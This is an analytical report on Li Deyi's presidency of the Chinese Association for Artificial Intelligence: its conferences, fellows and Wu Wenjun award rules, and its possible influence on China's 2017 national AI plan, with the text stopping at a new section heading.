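# Li Deyi's leadership of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence

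## Li Deyi and the association he led

Li Deyi (李德毅, born 1944) is a Chinese computer scientist and a major general in the People's Liberation Army. He was president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), a national learned society, when the Chinese government made AI a national priority, most visibly in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017. He later became the association's honorary president. The whole field received more money and official attention in those years, so the association's growth under Li does not by itself show what he contributed.

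### Career and the cloud model

Li took his doctorate in Edinburgh and is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a national academy whose members hold the title of academician. Hangzhou Dianzi University's short biography, *李德毅* (2019), also lists him as director of the information science department of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a government funder of research, and as honorary president of a society for command and control. It credits him with a proof that relational databases and predicate logic are equivalent, more than 140 journal papers, and eight books. It also credits him with major engineering work on national electronic information systems, but gives no dates or details for that work. Li's *新一代人工智能十问* ("Ten Questions on the New Generation of AI") lists his affiliation as the Academy of Military Sciences, a research institution of the Chinese armed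 forces.

His best-known theoretical work is the cloud model, which handles uncertainty by converting between the vague words people reason with and the numbers computers use. World Robot Conference's *LI Deyi*, a speaker profile, describes it as a two-way transformation between qualitative concepts and quantitative data. The model represents a concept by three numbers: a typical value (Ex), a width (En) and a measure of how much that width varies (He). To generate data from a concept, a program draws a width w from a normal distribution with mean En and standard deviation He. It then draws a value x from a normal distribution with mean Ex and standard deviation w, and assigns x a degree of membership in the concept equal to exp(−(x − Ex)² / 2w²). Repeating this thousands of times produces a scatter of points, the "cloud". The reverse procedure estimates the three numbers from data.

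Suppose "young" has a typical age of 25, a width of 5 years and an unsettledness of 0.5. A thirty-year-old then counts as young to a degree of about 0.6, but most draws of the width give a figure between 0.46 and 0.71, much as people disagree about the word. An ordinary fuzzy set, the older way of handling such words, gives one fixed number for each age.

Li carried the same interest into driverless vehicles, where his "driving brain" software imitates the uncertainty of human driving.

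By the time AI became a national priority, Li was an academician, a general and a specialist in driverless cars as well as the president of CAAI. Officials might have invited him to advise or give a speech because of any of those other roles as easily as because he led the association.

### A learned society under state supervision

Researchers founded the association in Changsha, Hunan province, in September 1981 and elected Qin Yuanxun as its first president. Zhangyue's textbook chapter *The Development History of AI in China* places the founding in the period of reform after the 1978 National Science Conference, when China began sending students to Western countries to learn AI and other new subjects. Yu Guangyuan, who hosted a large symposium at the founding meeting, urged active support for what he called a newly emerging science.

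The association started a journal in 1982 and opened a branch for intelligent robots in 1993. In 2006 it hosted a Chinese chess match in which a supercomputer beat human masters by 11 to 9. In 2009 it led a proposal to the Ministry of Education and the national committee on academic degrees to make "intelligent science and technology" a separate discipline for master's and doctoral degrees.

By 2022 the association had 51 branches, 43 of them specialist committees, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *SJTU Professor Yang Xiaokang Elected Member of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The university also reports that the association may recommend candidates for academician, is registered with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, and belongs to the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the umbrella body for such societies.

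That membership brings obligations to the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), which its charter, *中国科学技术协会章程* (2021), defines as a people's organisation under the leadership of the Communist Party and a bridge between scientists and the Party and government. CAST's *中国科学技术协会全国学会组织通则* (2019) sets the rules for member societies. A society must apply to CAST six months before its council's term ends, and must obtain a second approval before it calls the members' congress that renews the council. To change the society's president, the council makes a proposal, which CAST must approve before the society goes through its own democratic procedure and registers the result with the state.

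Under the same rules, CAST expects societies to hold conferences, popularise science, give prizes and recommend talented people. They are also expected to organise scientists to advise on national strategies, plans, policies and laws, and to take on tasks that government hands over, such as evaluating technology and drafting standards. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the association among China's AI policy initiatives in *Chinese Association for AI* (2025), with 1981 as the starting year. Since every national society has a standing duty to advise government, evidence that CAAI advised on a plan would show that it was doing its job. Evidence of special influence would have to be more specific, such as a proposal from the association that later appeared in the plan's text.

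Ministries seeking advice on AI could also turn to societies other than CAAI. The China Computer Federation covers computing as a whole. Under its charter, *中国计算机学会章程* (2024), it answers to CAST and the Ministry of Civil Affairs and advises government on its field. The Chinese Association of Automation, which dates from 1961, works on automation, information and "intelligence science and technology", and reports more than 80,000 individual members and 63 technical committees. CAAI is twenty years younger and deals only with AI. Shanghai Jiao Tong University calls it the only national association for intelligent science and technology with state registration. This is true of its name and remit but could mislead readers about the field, since the computer federation has its own committee on AI and pattern recognition, which helps to organise a national conference on machine learning every two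 years.

### What a president and an honorary president do

Under CAST's rules, a society's highest authority is its members' congress, which meets every four or five years. A council runs the society between congresses. It elects the president and vice-presidents, sets up branches and reports to the members on work and finances. The council has to meet only once a year, so a smaller standing council, which meets at least every six months, usually does much of this work.

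The president's formal powers are modest. He convenes and chairs the council, checks that its resolutions take effect, signs important documents and acts as the society's legal representative. He also nominates the secretary-general, subject to the council's approval. The secretary-general manages the office, carries out the annual plan and coordinates the branches, and may not also be president. Each society writes its own charter on this basis, so CAAI's practice may differ in detail. At the China Computer Federation, for instance, the members' congress chooses the president directly. The federation's *CCF Elected a New President* (2019) reports that a meeting of more than 450 representatives and board candidates elected Mei Hong in October 2019.

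Conferences and prizes that the association launched during Li's presidency passed through a council, a secretary-general and often a specialist committee. Because of this division of labour, his signature or opening speech shows that he approved a project, but further evidence, such as minutes or a colleague's recollection, is needed to show that he proposed it or pushed it through.

CAST's rules do not define an honorary president, although they require retired senior officials to get approval even for honorary posts from the authorities that manage their careers. The nearest guide is the China Computer Federation's council regulations, *中国计算机学会理事会条例* (2020), which allow the members' congress to confer the title on a former president who has made a major contribution. The holder keeps it for life and has no vote. CAAI may not follow the same rule, but Li's known activities since leaving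 the presidency, such as attending opening ceremonies and sitting on steering committees, are consistent with it. The previous honorary president was the mathematician Wu Wenjun, a pioneer of machine theorem proving. The association named its main award after him.

### The dates of his presidency

Li was president by December 2016. He apparently still held the post at the end of August 2019, when Liao (2019), in *A Look Inside the 2019 World AI Conference's Main Forum*, captioned a photograph of his keynote speech with the title "chairman", a common English translation of the same title. By 25 July 2020 the president was Dai Qionghai, an academician and dean at Tsinghua University, who opened the association's annual technology conference in Hangzhou that day. Tsinghua's report on the event listed Li among the guests as "Honorary Director", another translation of honorary president.

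If Liao's caption was up to date, the handover took place between those two dates. The Hangzhou Dianzi biography still lists Li as president on 4 November 2019, which would shorten that period by two months. But universities seldom revise such biographies, and this one may repeat an older text.

The date of Li's first election is uncertain, and so is the list of presidents who served between Qin and him. CAST's rules of January 2019 limit a president in principle to two consecutive terms of four or five years each. If Li stayed within that limit, he took office no earlier than about 2009. The rules also normally require a president to be no older than seventy on taking office. Li reached seventy in 2014, so an election in or before that year would have been routine. A five-year term from 2014 would have ended in 2019, close to when he stepped down. A further term would have needed an exception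 for his age, and possibly for the number of terms. This reconstruction remains a guess because his elections took place under earlier versions of the rules.

The uncertainty about Li's dates in office matters little for the 2017 plan, since he was president both before and after it appeared. It matters more for the Wu Wenjun award, which the association set up in 2011. Without a starting date for Li's presidency, nobody can say whether the award was his project or his predecessor's.

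Dai has led the association since the handover. China Daily's *Experts sharpen focus on new frontiers of AI* (2025) calls him chairman, and he was still president in 2026. NetEase's *ACAIT2026丨第十届亚洲人工智能技术大会征稿通知*, a call for papers for an Asian AI conference in Chongqing that autumn, lists Dai as conference chair and Li on the steering committee as honorary president.

### Where the evidence comes from

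Most of what is public about Li's presidency comes from people with a reason to speak well of it. The association's own announcements are the best source for dates, prizewinners and committee names, but the worst for judging importance. Universities often repeat what the association writes. Tsinghua, for example, described the 2020 conference as one of the largest and most influential in China and reported an online attendance of more than 2.6 million on the first day, but credited the text and pictures to the association's own member centre. When two such accounts agree, they may therefore come from the same source. Universities also have their own honours to publicise, as Shanghai Jiao Tong University did when one of its professors received the association's highest academic honour.

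Policy documents are more reliable about what the government decided and which bodies it gave work to. They seldom record who proposed a passage or whose advice officials rejected, so a society may have influenced a policy without the documents showing it. It is also easy to overestimate a society's influence, since a meeting held shortly before a plan appeared may have had no effect on it.

Interviews and articles give Li's views at first hand, but in the state press the interviewer chooses the topics. In *未来的15年到20年,将是人工智能的时代*, a December 2016 interview with Zhejiang Online, the interviewer asked Li how to understand a remark by Xi Jinping about "revolutionary change". Li praised Xi's words, then recalled Xi's visit to a display of driverless cars. An interview like this shows what Li was willing to tell the public about AI, but it is unlikely to reveal advice he gave in private or any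 disagreement with official policy.

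## The association's own records: conferences, fellows and the Wu Wenjun award

While Li was president, CAAI started two series of national conferences, named its first fellows and issued detailed rules for the Wu Wenjun award. Public announcements and rulebooks give dates, names and procedures for most of this, but they include few figures on the association's size and seldom mention Li except as a speaker or honorary chair.

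### Members, branches and journals

No membership totals appear to have been published for the start or end of Li's presidency. China Daily's *CAAI's service center to settle in Zhongguancun* describes a membership centre that opened in a Beijing science park on 20 January 2018, with plans for a club for entrepreneurs, another for young scientists and a training base. The association set it up with China Fortune Land Development, a property company. The article is about services for members but does not give their number. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's 2022 report gives a figure of 111 "members", but the word is a mistranslation, and the figure counts the association's fellows, a small elected group.

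The association's branches are almost as hard to trace. The university's count of 51 dates from 2022, when Dai Qionghai had led the association for at least two years. Without a similar count from Li's years, it is unclear how many of the 51 opened under him.

The branches also did much of their work without the president. In April 2014, the University of Science and Technology of China hosted a meeting of the association's machine learning committee, chaired by Professor Enhong Chen. More than twenty members from leading universities reviewed their 2013 conference and planned the next one, for 2015 (USTC, 2014).

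Zhangyue's textbook history lists a journal founded in 2006 as China's third AI journal, after those founded in 1982 and 1987. It mentions no later journals, so it provides no information about journal publishing under Li.

### The conferences

The first China AI Conference was scheduled for 26 and 27 July 2015 at the Beijing Friendship Hotel. A month earlier, 子曰 (2015) announced it in *CCAI2015* as an attempt to create the country's largest and highest-level AI meeting. CSDN, a Chinese website for software developers, organised it for the association. Li was one of two honorary chairs and was listed first among the invited speakers. The announcement calls him the association's president, so he was in office by June 2015.

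The conference chair was Tan Tieniu, a specialist in iris recognition who was a vice-president of the association by the following year. Three other researchers chaired the programme committee. Honorary chairs usually leave the programme to others, so Tan and the committee probably did more than Li to shape the event. Its four forums covered machine learning and pattern recognition, AI and cognitive science, big data, and the future of intelligent robots. The speakers included academicians as well as executives from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek.

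According to Zhangyue, the association published five white papers at the conference, on intelligent robots, natural language understanding, pattern recognition, intelligent driving and machine learning. The textbook describes them as an outline of how the related industries were developing and a guide to where they should go, but doesn't name their authors. Four of the subjects match specialist committees listed in the same textbook, and those committees probably drafted the papers. Li may well have contributed to the paper on intelligent driving, his own research field, but this is a guess based only on the subject.

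In April 2016 the association joined more than twenty other national societies in Beijing for the first Global AI Technology Conference, which also marked sixty years since the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. According to the textbook, the association initiated the event, but the book does not describe Li's part in it.

The second China AI Conference followed on 26 and 27 August 2016, under the guidance of CAST and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Huodongjia (2016), an events site, reports nearly forty speakers and an audience of more than a thousand from several hundred companies and research institutions. This seems to be the only attendance figure for a conference held under Li. Li gave one of the main talks, but Tan made the policy proposal that drew attention. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Expert Calls for Long-term Blueprint for China's AI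 Industry* (2016) reports that Tan asked for a plan to guide AI research for at least a decade.

The conference moved to Shenzhen for its fourth edition in July 2018. Quality Alchemist, an attendee who blogs for quality-control professionals, described it in *CAAI Chinese Congress on Artificial Intelligence 2018 (中国人工智能大会)* (2018) as the largest official AI conference in China. The blogger met Li there and had a photograph taken with him, a small piece of evidence from outside the association that Li attended in person and was accessible to ordinary participants.

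Both conference series continued after Li stepped down. The Hangzhou conference of July 2020, at which Dai spoke as president and Li was a guest, belonged to the series that began in April 2016. Tsinghua University's report lists six keynote talks, twenty forums, fifteen Chinese and foreign academicians and more than a hundred other experts and entrepreneurs. The government of Hangzhou's Yuhang district co-hosted the event. The first day had an online audience of 2.6 million, which may include people who watched for only a minute. This figure is not comparable with the 2016 one, which counted people in a hall at a different conference. The other series reached Chengdu in October 2021, where Dai and the city's mayor spoke at the opening, according to Sichuan University's *Chinese Congress on Artificial Intelligence Convened in Chengdu* (2021).

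These records show that the association became good at gathering people, and that companies and local governments wanted to take part. It is harder to tell whether it would have done the same under another president, because interest in AI was rising everywhere. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. *"弱人工智能+"时代来了*, published in the journal *科技导报* (2016), reported that AlphaGo's matches had set off a new wave of discussion about AI when Chinese ministries were already drafting an action plan. The match was excellent publicity for the anniversary conference, which opened in Beijing within weeks.

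The first China AI Conference took place eight months before AlphaGo's match with Lee, so AlphaGo cannot explain it. But in their announcement, the organisers presented the conference as a response to other developments of the time, namely mobile internet, big data, wearable devices and driverless cars. The sixtieth-anniversary event also had a precedent. In August 2006 the association celebrated the field's fiftieth anniversary in Beijing, also with other societies, and the programme included the chess match between a supercomputer and human masters. A sixtieth-anniversary conference was therefore likely whoever was president, though perhaps on a smaller scale.

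The annual China AI Conference is more plausibly an achievement of Li's presidency, since it was new and it lasted. But the known division of work suggests that Tan and the organising bodies deserve more of the credit than Li. Minutes showing who proposed the series would resolve the question.

### The first fellows

The association set up its fellowship in 2017 and announced the first fellows in January 2018. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *Zheng Nanning and Xu Zongben elected to be CAAI fellows* describes the title as an honour for individual members who have made exceptional scientific contributions and become prominent in their area. The article names seven of the first fellows, all academicians or alumni of the university: Zheng Nanning, Xu Zongben, Cai Zixing, Jiao Licheng, Li Bohu, Tan Tieniu and Wang Guoyin. It does not give the size of the group or mention Li Deyi.

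By 2022 the association had 111 fellows, 13 of them elected that year. Existing fellows nominate candidates and two committees review them, followed by a vote and a period of public notice. The first fellows must have been chosen another way, since no fellows yet existed to nominate them.

Under the award rules that the association adopted in the same month, a single fellow could recommend a candidate for most categories of the Wu Wenjun award. Academicians and holders of certain national talent titles could also do so alone, while members of the standing council had to act in groups of three. Companies, public institutions and the association's own committees could recommend candidates too.

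### The origin and funding of the Wu Wenjun award

The association set up the Wu Wenjun award in 2011 with the support of Wu, who died in May 2017. Li may not yet have been president in 2011, but he presided over several later rounds, including the seventh, whose winners received their prizes in Suzhou in December 2017.

The association's Wu Wenjun award is officially registered. Its charter, *吴文俊人工智能科学技术奖励条例* (2018), cites licence number 0218 from the Ministry of Science and Technology and the national office for science and technology awards. The licence classes it as an award set up by "social forces", the term Chinese regulations use for bodies other than the state. The national office gives guidance on procedure but does not choose the winners or provide the money.

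The money for the Wu Wenjun award comes from donations by companies, other organisations and individuals, which an award office within the association raises. These donations also cover the office's running costs, including salaries, rent and the ceremony. Each year the office reports its income and spending to the donors and the award committee, and it must accept an audit. Total prize money has no fixed limit and depends on how much the office raises.

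This arrangement risks a conflict of interest, because the technology companies most likely to donate are also likely to enter projects. The 2018 rules require reviewers to withdraw from cases in which they have an interest and forbid outside interference, but they do not bar donors from entering. They also entitle large donors to publicity, and under the charter the office tells donors the results before the public announcement. None of this is evidence that a donor ever bought a prize.

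### How a project won a prize under the 2018 rules

The association's standing council approved the charter on 20 January 2018. The implementing rules, *吴文俊人工智能科学技术奖励实施细则* (2018), set out the procedure and carry the same date. Both texts limit the youth award to people born on or after 31 July 1984 and no older than 35 on 31 July of the year of entry. Those limits fit the 2019 round, so the public copies were probably updated after January 2018.

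Suppose a university team has invented a sensor for robots and wants the award for technological invention. The team first needs a recommendation from a company, a public institution, one of the association's committees or a qualified individual. It must show that the invention has a patent or has passed a formal evaluation, and that it has been in use for at least two years. An invention that has already won a state or provincial prize is in principle ineligible, as is one whose ownership is in dispute. Each team member may enter only one project that year. The team then submits bound papers with evidence such as test reports, sales contracts and letters from users.

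The award office checks that the papers are complete and publishes the list of accepted entries. Anyone may object within ten days, but must sign the objection, since the office generally ignores anonymous ones. Experts then make a first selection online or at a meeting. They vote by signed ballot, and each expert has a limited number of votes.

If the sensor passes the first review, the team defends it before a final panel of eleven to thirteen experts, at least a third of whom must differ from the previous year's. A first prize needs two-thirds of the votes, or nine on a panel of thirteen. A second prize needs more than half, and the panel confirms third prizes on the recommendation of the first reviewers. First prizes may go to at most 5 per cent of all entries, second prizes to 10 per cent and third prizes to 15 per cent. From 200 entries, at most ten projects could win a first prize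 and at most sixty could win any prize.

The panel's decision goes to the award committee, which has fifteen to twenty people, and then to the association's president for final approval. After another ten days for objections, the team receives a certificate and, for a first prize, 30,000 yuan. A second prize is worth 20,000 yuan and a third 10,000. Because it has a first prize, the sensor may also become a candidate for a state science and technology award. A team that wins nothing must wait a year before entering the same work again.

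These rules are the clearest evidence of Li's formal power in the association. As president he approved the list of experts, nominated and appointed the head of the final panel, chaired the award committee and signed off on the winners. He also approved the members of the supervisory committee meant to oversee the process, which left that committee poorly placed to challenge him. The panel's votes still limited what he could do, and the rules do not show whether he ever changed a result or how closely he reviewed the lists he approved.

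### Changes after 2018

The 2018 charter set out six award categories. The highest achievement award, worth one million yuan, went to at most one person a year, who had to have worked in AI for at least thirty years. The outstanding contribution award went to at most two people. Three categories honoured projects in natural science, technological invention, and scientific and technological progress. The progress category had separate sections for popular science and for company innovation programmes. The sixth category was for young researchers.

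By the 2021 round, the Wu Wenjun award had eight categories. The association's nomination notice (中国人工智能学会, 2021) adds a special award for AI chips and another for doctoral theses. It also excludes classified projects, whereas the 2018 rules had provided for objections to defence projects. The 2023 round kept the same eight categories under a revised charter that took effect in November 2022. The charter presents the chip award as a response to "chokepoint" technologies, the usual Chinese term for those that foreign suppliers could cut off. The chip and thesis awards both first appear in documents from after Li's presidency.

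From 2021 at the latest, individuals could nominate a project only in groups of five or more. The revised charter kept that requirement, while the implementing rules of 2022 let a larger share of entries win than in 2018. The main differences between the 2018 and 2022 texts are these:

| | January 2018 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals needed to nominate a project | One academician, fellow or holder of certain talent titles, or three standing council members | Five qualified people jointly |
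| Final vote | Signed ballot | Secret ballot |
| Largest share of project entries that could win | 30% | 40% |
| Largest share that could win a first prize or better | 5% | 7% |
| Limit on project prizes | None in principle | 100 a year |
| Youth awards a year | Up to 10 | Up to 15 |

The secret ballot was an improvement, because a reviewer who signs a vote may hesitate to oppose a powerful colleague. But the president also became chair of the review committee, so the award depended more on him than it had under Li.

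Nankai University's *NKU Professor Receives 2023 Wu Wenjun Outstanding Youth Award for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports 70 awards for 2023, 15 of them to young researchers. According to Harbin Institute of Technology, the association honoured 116 achievements and individuals for 2025, about two-thirds more than for 2023. No comparable totals are available for Li's presidency, and they cannot be calculated from the 2018 quotas, which are percentages of an unknown number of entries. It is therefore impossible to say whether the award grew faster under Li or under Dai.

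### Is it China's highest AI prize?

Winners' institutions regularly call the Wu Wenjun award the highest in Chinese AI. A research team at the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology did so in *Our team was awarded the Seventh Wu Wenjun Artificial Intelligence Natural Science Award* (2017), and Nankai and Harbin have since used nearly the same words. All three present this as a general opinion, and none names anyone outside the association who holds it. The association's own 2022 charter commits it to raising the authority of "the highest award" in intelligent science and technology, so winners' use of the phrase is weak evidence that the description is true.

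The Wu Wenjun award officially ranks below the state's science and technology awards, and the association treats it that way. Its 2018 rules place the prize at the level of provincial or ministerial awards, one step below national ones. From 2022, its award committee was to put forward three to five of the top winning projects each year for state awards. Nankai and the Shenzhen team both acknowledge that the prize is non-governmental.

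The award may well be the most prestigious Chinese prize for AI alone. It is officially registered, had a top prize of a million yuan under the 2018 rules, and can lead to a state award. By 2024 the association had changed the name of its top category from the "Highest Achievement Award" to the more modest "Achievement Award". The winner that year was Xu Zongben, one of the first fellows, and his university, Xi'an Jiaotong, announced the news under the title *XJTU academician wins AI sector's highest national honor*.

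## Policy documents: the association and the 2017 national AI plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and published it on 20 July. Its notice, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), went to every ministry and provincial government. The plan's best-known goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with earlier targets for 2020 and 2025. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), an English version by specialists in Chinese technology policy, gives them as follows:

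| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | In step with advanced countries | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Theory, technology and applications lead the world |
| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
| Rules | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas | First system of laws and norms, and the means to assess and control AI safety | More complete laws and norms |

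The plan also has sections on law, ethics and safety. It calls for research on civil and criminal responsibility for AI systems, and on privacy and property. Safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots were to come first because these uses were already fairly well established. The State Council wanted a code of conduct for AI product designers, and a two-tier system that would hold designers accountable and supervise how others apply the technology. Officials were to monitor effects on jobs first, and effects on social ethics in the longer term.

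Most of this was an instruction to start work, so someone still had to draft the rules. Learned societies could offer to help, as CAAI did on ethics in 2018.

### The 2009 discipline proposal

The association's best-documented advice to government came eight years before the plan and concerned university degrees. The Chinese government keeps a catalogue of academic disciplines, which universities use as the basis for awarding degrees. Its main headings are "first-level disciplines", and AI was not one of them. The State Council's degrees committee and the Ministry of Education opened a revision of the catalogue with *关于修订学位授予和人才培养学科目录的通知* (2009). The association led a proposal for a first-level discipline of "intelligent science and technology" the same year, probably in response. According to Zhangyue, the association argued that the country was moving from the spread of information technology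 to the spread of intelligent technology, and should train senior specialists in advance.

Li may not yet have been president when the association submitted its 2009 proposal, and the campaign had begun years earlier. Liu, Wang and Yin (2003) had already called for an independent first-level discipline in *智能科学与技术学科的建设与发展问题*. Zhong, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2005), in *在若干高校设置“智能科学与技术”本科专业的建议*, trace the parallel effort to create undergraduate degrees to an association conference in December 2001. They wrote to the education authorities on behalf of the association's education committee. By March 2005 the ministry had approved degrees in the subject at four universities, beginning with Peking University. Most of the credit for the idea therefore belongs to Zhong Yixin and other university teachers, even if Li was already president in 2009.

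The proposal seems to have had little immediate success, since in July 2017 the State Council was still calling for work to build an AI discipline. It also called for AI majors, AI institutes at pilot universities and more places for master's and doctoral students. Of the association's known proposals, this one most closely matches the text of the plan, but the match is weak evidence of influence. The two documents are eight years apart, and by 2017 a shortage of AI specialists gave companies and universities their own reasons to ask for more degrees.

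### The 2016 action plan and the call for a longer one

In May 2016 China's Ministry of Science and Technology and its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued a three-year action plan under the slogan "Internet Plus". According to Zhangyue, the plan had three main areas and nine projects. The government wanted basic infrastructure, shared platforms and an AI industry worth billions of yuan by 2018, according to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a report for the American think tank Center for a New American Security.

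The association had held its sixtieth-anniversary conference a month earlier, but the conference is unlikely to have prompted the action plan, which ministries were already drafting by March.

A better case for the association's influence rests on its August 2016 conference, where Tan Tieniu, one of the association's senior figures, asked for a plan to guide AI research for at least a decade. Eleven months later, the State Council published a thirteen-year plan. But other people wanted something similar. Kania notes that Li Yanhong, the head of the internet company Baidu, had been promoting a "China Brain" programme since 2015, and suggests that later government policy may partly reflect such lobbying.

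There appears to be no public record of Li Deyi himself advising a ministry or the Chinese Academy of Engineering during these months, though he may have done so privately. He supported the national push for AI in his December 2016 interview with Zhejiang Online, but that was a public comment on existing policy.

### Whose ideas reached the text

The Ministry of Science and Technology led work on the plan. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) attributes this role to the ministry's experience running earlier research programmes related to AI. The best public evidence that an expert influenced the text is wording in the plan that the expert had already published.

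Pan Yunhe, an academician at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, has the strongest claim by this test. Pan (2016) argued in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* that the internet, sensor networks and big data had changed the conditions for AI so much that the field was entering a new stage. The paper came out in the academy's journal *Engineering* in December 2016, seven months before the plan. The ministry used the same name, "AI 2.0", when it added AI to the state's list of very large research projects.

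The resemblance goes beyond the name. The plan's opening pages list five directions for AI:

- learning from large amounts of data;
- combining different media, such as text, images and sound;
- joining human and machine intelligence;
- "swarm" intelligence, which pools the abilities of many participants over a network;
- autonomous systems, such as driverless vehicles.

*人工智能的回顾与展望* (Wu, Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2018), a review of research priorities, gives the same five directions and cites two of Pan's articles for them. One appeared after the plan, but the other is the December 2016 paper. A second likely source for the third direction is *Hybrid-augmented intelligence* (Zheng, Liu and Ren, February 2017), which sets out a research programme for joining human and machine intelligence. Zheng Nanning, its first author, later joined the government's advisory committee on AI.

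The plan contains one possible trace of Li's influence. Its list of technical platforms to build includes "'human-in-the-loop' driving brains", meaning driving software that keeps a person involved in its decisions. "Driving brain" is Li's name for his own software, which suggests that somebody involved in the drafting knew his research. Li may have suggested the item himself. But the plan lists it under the joining of human and machine intelligence, which was Zheng's subject, so Zheng or another expert could have borrowed the term.

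Even if the phrase came from Li, it would reflect his research on driverless cars more than his post at CAAI. It is also only one entry in a long list, whereas Pan's five directions organise the plan's whole research programme.

### The strategic advisory committee

The science ministry announced a Strategic Advisory Committee on 15 November 2017, four months after the plan came out. Murphy, the translation lead at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), profiled all 27 members, and Li was not among them. Pan headed the committee, and sixteen other academicians served under him, including Zheng and Gao Wen, a computer vision specialist at Peking University. Five members came from companies.

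Li's absence from the committee shows that the ministry could form a large panel of senior AI experts without including the president of the national AI association. He may still have had a part in the plan, since the government created the committee to advise on carrying it out. His military rank is unlikely to be the reason he was left out, because Triolo and Goodrich list a member from the army's political department and another from the National University of Defense Technology.

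The association had several connections to the committee. Zheng, Li Bohu and Xu Zongben were members, and two months later all three were among the first CAAI fellows. Triolo and Goodrich also call Pan a deputy chairman of the association. If they are right, the ministry passed over the association's president and chose one of his deputies to lead the committee. The appointment would then reflect Pan's own standing and his work on AI 2.0 more than either man's rank in the association.

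The committee's importance is uncertain. A member from the e-commerce company Alibaba described the committee's job as giving the government professional and strategic guidance, especially on industry. But Murphy found Chinese press reports of only two events that the whole committee attended, the launch and a meeting in February 2019. Its members may have done more in smaller groups.

Tan was not a member either, but in 2018 he lectured on AI to a more powerful audience, the standing committee of the National People's Congress, which passes laws when the full legislature is not sitting. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, told the legislators that AI had made great progress on narrow tasks, but that machines with general intelligence were still at an early stage. He warned that unrealistic goals had caused several of the field's past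 downturns. He also spoke of risks to privacy, ethics and security, and of a possible investment bubble. The published text lists him as deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Tan's case shows that a scientist could have access to national leaders without a seat on the committee. Li could have had such access too, but no comparable lecture by him is known.

### The 2018 review of research priorities

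Li did take part in at least one official discussion of how to follow up the plan. On 2 and 3 December 2017, the National Natural Science Foundation held a forum in Changsha on basic AI theory and its use in manufacturing. Wu and colleagues report that 54 experts and more than twenty younger researchers attended, from 34 universities, institutes and companies. Their 2018 review grew out of the forum and recommended what the foundation should fund over the next five years. Li is the tenth of its sixteen authors, who also include Pan, Gao, Zheng and three members of the foundation's information science department.

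The review credits deep learning with striking results in recognising images and speech, but finds that it depends too much on labelled data, that its results are hard to explain and that it cannot reason well about causes. It proposes nineteen research directions. Several concern the brain, including how it stores memories and how chips might copy its low energy use. Others cover language, quantum machine learning and AI that copes with changing surroundings. The last four are about factories that process raw materials, such as steelworks and chemical plants.

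This is the firmest evidence that a government body consulted Li on AI policy after the plan. His influence on the result is harder to find. The proposals on memory and on reasoning under uncertainty are close to his interests, but many other researchers had the same interests. The review has no separate section on driverless vehicles and does not mention his cloud model. It cites three works by Pan and none by Li. He may still have argued for some of the proposals at the forum, since a joint text seldom shows who suggested what.

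Li's authorship may also have had nothing to do with the association. The review lists him under the army's Academy of Military Sciences, and he had directed the department that helped to write it, according to his university biography.

### The association takes up the plan

After July 2017, the plan began to influence the association's documents. The first article of the Wu Wenjun award's January 2018 charter lists speeding up the plan's implementation as one of the award's purposes. As chair of the award committee, Li was formally responsible for pursuing that aim.

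Here the government influenced the association. By citing a national plan, the association showed that it supported official policy, which could help the award's standing with ministries and donors. The new purpose made little visible difference to who could win, since none of the prize categories is tied to the plan's five directions or its targets.

The association's work on ethics was a more practical response. In 2018 it appointed Chen Xiaoping, who directs the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, to set up a professional committee on AI ethics and draft guidelines. Xinhua's *AI association to draft ethics guidelines* (2019) made the work public in January 2019. Chen told Xinhua that AI differs from other technologies because many of its applications could act autonomously. AI Business' *Leading AI Scientist Appointed To Form China's Ethics Board*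 (2019) reported his view that the technology was close enough to large-scale use to need ethical rules. The trade publication called the association "China's state body for AI", which overstates its authority, because a learned society cannot bind companies or ministries.

The appointment came during Li's presidency and fitted the State Council's target of having the first ethical norms by 2020. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019), published that June, still described Chen as the person responsible for drafting the guidelines. His committee does not appear to have published a finished set.

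*中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, an article in *Engineering*, reports that the science ministry meanwhile set up its own national committee on AI governance in 2019, and that principles for responsible AI followed the same year. In 2021 the committee issued *新一代人工智能伦理规范*, a set of ethical norms with six basic requirements and eighteen specific ones, which it presented as a way of carrying out the 2017 plan. The association had started early, but the official texts came from the ministry's committee. Chen's group may have contributed ideas to them, though nothing public confirms it.

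### Li's military post

Foreign analysts have taken an interest in Li mainly because he was a general as well as the head of a civilian society. Kania uses him as an example of how the boundary between civilian and military research can blur in China. She lists his affiliation with Tsinghua University and his past posts as a researcher and deputy director at the military's 61st Research Institute. That institute was central to developing the army's integrated command platform, a system for directing forces. Kania adds that Li's academic work, such as his work on self-driving cars, often has potential military uses.

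Li's two posts fit the 2017 plan's section on "military-civilian integration", which calls for regular contact between universities, companies and military organisations, and for two-way technology transfer. But he held both posts before the plan appeared, so the plan does not explain them. Holding both also does not show that the association worked for the army. Kania, in discussing Li, gives no example of research that the association passed to the military, and a self-driving car would have potential military uses whoever built it.

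The 2018 review is a more concrete case of overlap, in which a researcher from a military academy helped a civilian foundation decide what to fund. Expertise passed from the army to civilian science, whereas foreign analysts worry most about the reverse.

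## Interviews and articles: what Li Deyi told the public about AI

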